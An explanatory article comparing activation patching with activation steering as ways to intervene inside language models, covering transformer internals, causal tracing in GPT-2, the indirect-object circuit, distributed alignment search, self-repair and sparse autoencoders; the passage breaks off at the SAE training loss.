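# Causal interventions in neural networks with and without locating neurons and attention heads

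## Two ways to intervene inside a language model

A causal intervention in a neural network is a deliberate change to the numbers that the network computes partway through a run. Researchers intervene in language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, either to find out how a model produces a behaviour or to alter that behaviour. In one approach, they replace the output of a small unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, and check whether the model's answer changes, in order to identify a unit that affects the behaviour. In the other, they shift the model's internal state in a direction that represents a concept, such as formality or refusal, without locating any unit. Researchers disagree about how useful it is to locate the unit. The search is slow, so a shift that works without it seems preferable, unless the search provides precision or understanding that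 the shift cannot.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

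$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term has gone in. Since each step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. That makes it natural to ask what the output would have been if one term of the sum had been different.

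The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all short vectors. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to give each of those positions a weight, then adds the weighted sum of their values to the stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can use this process to carry information about the building to the last word, where the model has to predict the city.

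The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, consists of neurons and processes each position separately. For each neuron, the MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

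The model's components are its attention heads, neurons and whole layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a component computes for one token, or a single number if the component is a neuron. Locating means finding which components carry a concept or produce a behaviour.

### Why changing an activation is an experiment

Suppose a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from the activations at a middle layer whether a sentence is about Paris. Its success shows that the activations contain this information, but later layers may not use it, and a sufficiently flexible probe may even be computing the property itself from other information. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses to be tested with interventions.

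An intervention holds the input fixed, alters one activation and lets the rest of the computation run. If nothing else differs between this run and the unaltered one, the alteration caused any difference in output. To control for other causes, the steering experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had the model always pick its most probable next token, which removed chance, and included a run with an edit of size zero to check for drift in the software. An unchanged output does not show that the activation is irrelevant, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else as well.

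In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied eight machine-learning practitioners debugging CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At first, the participants saw only scores for how much each internal feature contributed to a prediction. Then they could turn features down or up, for instance turning off one that responded to "woman" to see whether it caused the label "nurse". All eight began to test hypotheses by intervening, and six based their trust on how the model responded rather than on the plausibility of an explanation alone. Some of this shift may be due to growing familiarity with the tool, since everyone did the two phases in the same order.

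### Patching and steering

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs that differ in one relevant respect and replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in the other. The researcher then measures how much closer this moves the output to that of the run that supplied the activation. Lincroft and colleagues use two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. Researchers call the two runs clean and corrupted, although the corrupted prompt may have nothing wrong with it.

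Steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs, or fixes the value of one learned feature, to change the model's behaviour. A multiplier, the steering strength, sets the size of the edit. To make a chatbot draft a more formal letter, for example, a user could average the model's activations on formal texts, subtract the average on informal ones, and add the difference while the model writes. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for nine languages and for attributes including formality and humour.

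### The trouble with single neurons

A neuron is the smallest component available for intervention, but many neurons do not stand for a single concept, so a researcher cannot always find one neuron for "blue" and turn it up or down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that one concept can also be spread over many neurons.

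The usual explanation for both facts is superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed using small artificial networks. On this account, a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions by representing each concept as a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one input.

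Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, where concept A has the direction (0.87, 0.5), B has (−0.87, 0.5), and C has (0, −1). The second neuron takes the value 0.5 for both A and B, so it has two meanings, and representing A requires both neurons. Setting the second neuron to zero weakens A and B by a quarter and removes C entirely. Intervening along a concept's direction works better, but it still affects the other concepts. A push of size 1 along A lowers the readings for B and C by 0.5 each. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces this interference.

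Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that intervening on a neuron with several meanings disturbs the causal pathways of all of them at once, so the researcher cannot tell which meaning produced the effect. This is the main reason many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction in activation space and a value on each token.

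Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and neurons with several meanings do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even though there are no more concepts than neurons. Some recent studies support using the neuron as a unit of analysis, so researchers may have moved too far away from it.

### What each method leaves the researcher to choose

A common shorthand makes patching the method that locates and steering the method that needs no location. Neither half is quite right.

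Patching can target components of any size. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list targets from the residual stream of a whole layer down to a head, a neuron or an SAE feature, and they advise starting with the larger ones. Cirillo and colleagues patched entire MLPs in a transformer that classifies sounds. They fed the model a recording of rain, replaced one layer's MLP output with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner, and repeated this for every layer. Patching the first layer's MLP raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction, as did patching the second or third. These results are causal evidence about three layers, but they don't identify individual neurons. Researchers can also patch after a search, replacing many components at once to check a set they already have in mind. Zhang, Zhang and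 colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, count patching as a steering method too, noting that the operation is the same and only the purpose differs.

Steering doesn't require locating a head or neuron, but it does require choosing a layer, token positions, a direction and a strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* added its vector at layer 40, at every token position, and chose that layer partly because half the network came after it. These choices affect the result. In the tests reported in *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), steering worked best around layer 14 of 32 and had a weaker effect in shallower or deeper layers. Searching for the best layer is a coarse form of locating. Gurgurov and colleagues avoid this search by steering at every layer, but they have to train a small gate that sets the strength from the current activation.

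Strength is the most awkward of the four. Too little changes nothing and too much degrades the text, and according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) practitioners still tune it ad hoc. The size of the residual stream varies with depth and between model families, so that one fixed number can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures strength relative to the activation $h$:

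$$h^{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one. At $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

Steering from a description in words automates the choice of direction, but researchers still make most of the other choices. HyperSteer, a system by Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), uses a trained network to turn an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" into a vector. Its developers chose to add the vector to the residual stream at layer 20, at all token positions. Another method uses the natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back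 into an activation. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) edited such texts to make a model double-check itself less, and converted the edits into one direction. He chose to add it at layer 20 of a small model, only at paragraph breaks after the first 255 tokens.

| Choice | Activation patching | SAE steering | Steering from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A clean and a corrupted prompt | A trained SAE and a feature from its dictionary | A description, or an edited explanation, and a network trained to convert it |
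| Component | A head, neuron, MLP or whole layer | None | None |
| Layer | Any, often all in turn | One with a trained SAE | Usually the one the converter was built for |
| Token positions | One, several or all | Often every generated token | All tokens, or chosen points such as paragraph breaks |
| Direction | None: the other run supplies the activation | The feature's direction | The converter's output |
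| Strength | None: the replacement is complete | A multiplier or a fixed feature value | A multiplier, unless the converter also sets the size |

Patching requires judgement despite its empty cells in the table, because the choice of prompts largely determines what is tested, as direction and strength do in steering. Patching traces the landmark if the corrupted prompt names a different one, but it traces the language if that prompt gives the Colosseum's name in Italian. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that the measure of output and the method of corrupting the prompt can also change the findings.

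### Four grounds of comparison

Precision, reliability, scalability and validity are the grounds on which patching and steering can meet. An intervention is precise if the target behaviour changes and other behaviours stay as they were. Barez and colleagues define a score for this, which they call specificity:

$$\text{Specificity}(S,B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}.$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on components $S$, and the sum runs over the target and a set of control behaviours. An edit that moves the target by 8 points and three controls by 1 point each scores 8/11, or about 0.73. An edit that barely moves the target and leaves the controls unchanged scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the effect size. The score also depends on the choice of controls. General knowledge is an obvious one. Gurgurov and colleagues found that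 two Llama models averaged 70.7% on knowledge and reasoning tests without steering, 62.3% with one constant-strength edit, and 41.6% with a language edit and a behavioural edit combined.

Reliability is the degree to which an intervention has its intended effect across prompts, concepts and models. An edit with a good average effect can still be unreliable, since it can work strongly on half the prompts and backfire on the rest. Patching results are similarly unreliable if a component found on one set of prompts no longer matters when the prompts are reworded.

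Scalability includes both the compute a method needs and its coverage, meaning the share of concepts it can reach. Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests, and large models have very many components. Steering takes little compute once the vector exists, but researchers must first train the SAE or the converter. On coverage, Cirillo and colleagues point out that an SAE's dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher wants to suppress.

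A successful intervention supports only a limited causal claim. When patching in an activation from the Eiffel Tower run changes "Rome" to "Paris", the researcher may conclude that the activation is enough to produce "Paris" in that context. Testing whether the model needs that activation requires a patch in the opposite direction. When a steering vector makes a letter formal, the researcher may conclude that the direction influences formality, but not yet that the model uses this direction when it writes formally without steering. The vector may have created an off-distribution activation, one that no ordinary input would produce. Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the patched activation occurred in a real run, but never alongside the other activations of the run that receives it.

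## The case for locating components first

Researchers who study circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, think an explanation of a model's behaviour should identify what each part does. A steering vector may make a model answer "Paris", but many different mechanisms would give that answer under the same steering, so the result doesn't show which one the model uses. A claim about what each part does implies testable predictions, for example that removing a certain head will break the behaviour or that a certain kind of sentence will confuse the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, expect such knowledge to help researchers predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs and fix its errors.

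Researchers in causal abstraction set a stricter standard. They start with a human-readable algorithm and look for where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. In the strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes, the researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and compares the two outputs. If the outputs match for every such change, the network behaves as the algorithm does under intervention, which is a much stronger finding than a match on ordinary inputs.

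Both groups need an experiment that changes one chosen thing and holds the rest fixed. Deleting an activation does this poorly, because the activation for "Colosseum" may also encode that the sentence is in English and concerns a place. Patching lets the researcher choose what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping activations between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and a prompt for its country keeps the landmark fixed and reveals the parts of the network that select which fact about it to recall.

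### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes the standard procedure, which adds a third run to the clean and corrupted ones. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records the output of the corrupted run on the Colosseum prompt. In the third run, called the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again while the researcher replaces one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

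The usual measure of output is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A component that raises the logits of all cities equally leaves it unchanged, so the measure ignores parts of the model that only establish that the answer is a city. To compare components, the researcher rescales the result:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

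In an invented example, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run (a difference of −2). Patching one head raises the difference to 2.5, so the recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean answer's lead, and a negative score means it pushed the output further towards "Rome".

A recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the head produces three quarters of the effect, because one head may act through another. A second head could score 0.6 on the same prompts. The score can also mislead if a patch damages the model. If the damage makes the two logits equal, for example, their difference rises from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.33, even though the patch added no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

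Researchers repeat the third run for each component and average the results over many pairs of prompts. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, did this for three models that answer questions about images. Each pair used the same question about where one object lay relative to another, but the two objects swapped positions between the clean and corrupted images. The researchers kept only pairs that a model answered correctly both times, because there is nothing to restore if its answer doesn't change. Among the heads in the part of each model that produces text, the highest recovery was 1.0 in a model with 272 such heads, but only 0.26 in a model with 1,152.

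Every head in the image encoder scored about zero. The encoder almost certainly matters, because the runs differed only in their images, which reach the rest of the model only through the encoder. It probably spreads an object's position over so many heads and tokens that restoring one head changes almost nothing. Patching one component at a time cannot detect information stored this way.

### Restoring and removing

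A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Researchers call this noising, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain why the two tests can give different results. In both circuits, components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output.

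| Circuit | Components found by restoring one at a time | Components found by removing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both inputs, restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted. If C needs only one, removing A has no effect as long as B still works. Real models contain both arrangements. Some heads rely on an earlier head, as in the first circuit, and some pairs of heads do the same job, as in the second. A search that only restores components or only removes them will therefore miss parts of some circuits.

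"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. The neuron is a point that all the relevant information passes through, and the rest of the circuit may lie upstream.

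Stöhr and colleagues used a more demanding test. They ranked the heads by recovery, kept the top few, and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the data. If the model still distinguished left from right, the top heads were sufficient. To test necessity, they averaged out the top heads and left the others unchanged. On this evidence they attribute the behaviour to about 1% of the heads in the part of the model that produces text. Users of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, can test either necessity or sufficiency by choosing the direction of patching between the preferred and the rejected answer.

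### Following one connection

An ordinary patch alters everything downstream of it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may write to the output directly, or it may feed a head B that does. Path patching separates these cases by letting the patch reach only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the version that circuit researchers know best. To test the connection from a sender head to a receiver, they proceed as follows:

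1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a replacement prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the replacement prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute.
3. Note what the receiver's input would have been in that run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver's input to the value noted.

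Because the other heads stay frozen in the second step, no influence can reach the receiver through a third head, so any change in the logit difference is the effect of that one connection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the idea into a general way of stating and testing claims about location. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this method covers any number of paths at once. The number of connections grows much faster than the number of components, so researchers often screen candidates with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate that takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

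### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made patching widely known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which searched for factual associations in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, used sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored clean activations at one layer and token position at a time, covering all of them, and recorded how much of the right answer's probability came back.

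Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs around that place recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. This site, in the middle of the network and well before the end of the sentence, was a new finding, whereas activations just before the prediction were expected to matter. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about a subject, and that attention in later layers carries it to the last word. They then edited facts at that site, but whether the tracing result explains the success of the edits is a separate question.

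*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* retested the location with 145 pairs of ordinary prompts, replacing one subject with another instead of adding noise. The clear peak near layer 16 mostly disappeared. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did, depending on how many layers the researchers patched together. Meng and colleagues had restored several neighbouring MLPs at once, which in the retest gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each MLP alone. When the researchers patched single layers, the peak was weak even with noise.

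The claim about the last token of the subject was also sensitive to the choice of metric. With replaced subjects, the effects there added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The retest did not show that the original result was false, and for some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. There is still good evidence that MLPs in the middle layers help recall facts, but much weaker evidence that they do so at one depth and one token.

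### Twenty-six heads and an indirect object

Wang and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to explain one behaviour in full, from input to output. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

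"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output, using path patching with replacement sentences that contained three unrelated names. It found three heads in the late layers that write the answer directly. These "name movers" placed on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. In a separate test, they reproduced the name they attended to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The next round of patching looked for what directs their attention and found four earlier heads that steer it away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition.

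The four middle heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences where only one of them differed. Both signals mattered, and in a simple formula fitted to the results, position had a weight of 2.31 and the name 0.99.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 18% of the model's heads. It includes only 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position, because each head matters at particular words. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. This changed the logit difference by 0.46, so they put the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance it reproduces, at 87%.

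Faithfulness was an easy test, since even a smaller circuit that left out several of the heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found one that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out. The analysis also keeps the MLPs in place without explaining them, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

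Even so, the account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk, and the model's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of cases to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

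Later patching confirmed the circuit and showed how hard it would have been to find with simpler methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* retested it by patching whole heads one at a time, and every head this picked out belonged to the circuit. But it missed at least two of the three name movers when the corruption changed the second mention of the subject, while almost every variant of the method found all three when the corruption changed the first two names.

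### Locating a subspace instead of a neuron

Both searches rely on the assumption that the model's own components are the right units, but under superposition a variable may not have its own neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to address this. DAS learns one or a few directions from data, at a layer and token position the researcher chooses, and patches them.

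Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h^{\text{target}} + D\,W h^{\text{source}}\big].$$

The matrix $W$ converts an activation to new coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy from the source run. The other coordinates keep their values from the target run, and $W^{-1}$ converts the result back. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the formula describes ordinary neuron patching.

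A made-up example shows how different the two patches can be. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with values (1, 2) in the target run and (3, 1) in the source run, and the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto that direction is 2.2 in the target run and 2.6 in the source run. Patching the direction raises the target's projection by 0.4 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, which gives (1.24, 2.32). This raises the second neuron from 2 to 2.32, whereas patching that neuron alone would lower it to 1.

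To learn $W$, the researcher first needs an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is the one for indirect objects and its variable is the repeated name. If the sentence contains Mary and John, the algorithm outputs "Mary" when the repeated name is John, and "John" when the researcher sets the variable to Mary. Training adjusts $W$, with the model's own weights frozen, until copying the chosen coordinates makes the network change its answers in the same way. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new cases in which the network's answer after the patch matches the algorithm's.

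The first experiments found perfect alignments on two small tasks, judging whether things are equal and judging whether one word entails another. In the second task, the supposed entailment variable could be split into representations of the individual words, so a perfect score was not enough to determine what the subspace represented. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by also learning the size of the subspace, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

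DAS lets advocates of locating answer the objection that neurons have mixed meanings, because they can claim that a variable sits at a certain layer and token without naming a neuron or a head. However, DAS searches with far more freedom than a list of heads allows. Grant and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues (2023) showing that the learned direction can work through a normally dormant part of the activation, a problem known as the subspace illusion. They also cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear search could align a network with any algorithm. Restricting $W$ to a linear map and testing on new inputs guard against the crudest overfitting, but a high score is convincing only if a low score was possible.

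### How much the location depends on the experiment

If a researcher can move or flatten a peak by changing the noise or the score, as the retests of GPT-2 suggest, the peak's location may depend more on the experiment than on the model.

Defenders of patching can reasonably reply that different contrasts between prompts should find different components, because they test for different information. Replacing the second mention of John locates the components that track which of the two names is the indirect object, and changing both names locates those that handle the names themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit, and they accept that a patching result is not evidence about prompts unlike those tested. This reply defends the method by narrowing its claims, so a researcher who reports finding "the heads for indirect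 objects" has found the heads that carry the difference between two sets of sentences.

Noise can break the mechanism under study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* measured the attention of the name mover heads. On clean sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names were replaced, they attended just as selectively, but to the other person. Under noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the four heads that direct the name movers then brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean value under replacement, but only 0.49 times under noise. Natural replacement prompts are therefore the better choice wherever they exist.

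There is also a reason to score patches by logit difference rather than probability, which can miss heads that push against the right answer. GPT-2 small contains two heads that push against the right name. In the corrupted run, that name already has a probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that, and a search based on probability overlooked one of the two heads. A search based on logit difference, which has no such floor, found both. Probability also distorts the size of helpful effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

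There is less agreement on how to ablate a head. Researchers can set its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other text. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set outputs to zero, perhaps because later layers rely on the average as a baseline. An average keeps whatever is constant across the sentences used to compute it, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, none of them repeated. Researchers have not agreed on an ablation method for whole circuits, and Miller and colleagues (2024) concluded that faithfulness scores are not robust.

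### When other parts compensate

A more troublesome objection is that intervening on one component can change what the others do. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their work. Eight of the 26 heads in the circuit are such backups, which do little of this work until the name movers are removed.

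McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed entire attention layers and saw other layers compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected it caused the compensation they saw, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found that several families of models also compensate for the removal of single heads, on ordinary text instead of specially built prompts.

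They measure this compensation by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head, and for some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of removal.

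Not all of this repair involves a backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the repair. Setting outputs to zero can change the stream's size sharply, which is a reason to avoid it. For one head they examined, zeroing a helpful output sometimes raised the correct answer's logit.

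Recent evidence suggests that layers adjust to one another even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbours was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly cancels what the previous one added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, as if to replace it. They caution that such large changes put the model in states it does not normally enter, and that the apparent replacement may have a separate cause.

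Both landmark searches used GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern, so they may have been easier than the same searches would be in most current models. In a model whose layers correct one another, patching a layer measures its contribution after the next layer has cancelled part of it.

Circuit researchers can partly work around compensation. Path patching freezes the other heads, which prevents them from compensating on the way to the receiver. Removing heads in groups exposes backups that single removals miss, and restoring a clean activation can reveal either of two redundant heads. Heimersheim and Nanda add that compensation is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues found that it made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing an important component still has a visible effect. That holds on average, but Rushing and Nanda measured enough variation that a study of a few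 prompts could still miss the component. Freezing the other heads also shows only how the intact model does the task, not what the model would do if an engineer permanently disabled the head.

### Heads that remove an effect and heads that restore it

If compensation and redundancy are common, the heads whose removal does the most damage to a behaviour may not be the ones that best restore it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured both effects for the same sets of heads. They gave Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, long strings of the letters B and C and asked for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They studied how far the logit difference between the words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 out of 200.

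Their removal score is the fraction of this shift that disappears when they set the chosen heads to zero. For the recovery score, they replace the heads' outputs with their averages from the other count and measure how close the resulting shift is to the full one. If the full shift is 2, recovery is 0.8 whether the patch produces a shift of 1.6 or overshoots to 2.4. One selection method searches for heads that do well on both scores, and the researchers compare it with a simpler baseline, sensitivity-only selection, using the same number of heads.

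| Order of the letters | Heads | Joint selection: removal / recovery | Sensitivity only: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

In every row, the baseline's heads are better at removing the effect, and the jointly selected heads are better at restoring it. This is partly by design, since joint selection rewards recovery. But the gain in recovery always came with some loss in removal, even where each method chose a single head. The differences are modest, at most 0.05 for removal and 0.11 for recovery, and both methods far outperform random heads from the same layers. Still, two researchers would publish different lists of heads if one tested only removal and the other only recovery.

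The lists of heads also depend on the order of the letters. When Li and colleagues tested eight heads selected for one order on another, recovery ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. A negative value means that the patched answer was further from the target than the unpatched one. Some heads also mattered beyond the artificial prompts. In a second task, the model read 16 short reports, some supporting the statement that an item was open and others that it was closed, and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Disabling eight heads selected only on letter strings, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Disabling eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points, and disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Li and colleagues cannot yet say whether the heads selected on letter strings help compare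 the evidence or only help produce a "yes" or a "no".

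## The case for steering with learned features

Researchers who use patching to find the heads and neurons that matter for a behaviour assume that these are the right units to look for. Researchers who steer with learned features think that a model's natural units are directions in activation space. Every head and MLP adds to the same residual stream, so many components can contribute to one direction, and one component can write along many directions. If a model stores "the Golden Gate Bridge" as a direction, researchers can change that concept directly by adding a vector along the direction, while a list of heads describes it only indirectly.

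Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found some support for this view when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. For a random sample of features, they looked for the neuron in earlier layers whose activation correlated most strongly with the feature's. For 82% of the features, even the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A search through single neurons would have missed most of these concepts, though a small group of neurons might represent one.

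A dictionary also lets researchers find features without knowing in advance what to look for. Patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in the property being studied, and DAS needs a hypothesized algorithm to test. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, object that earlier methods for studying fine-grained units require researchers to "begin with the answer". An SAE learns from ordinary text without labels, and one training run yields thousands or millions of features, some for concepts that nobody had thought to test.

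### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE has two layers. The encoder gives each feature $i$ a value on the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its value:

$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

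If the directions have length one, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

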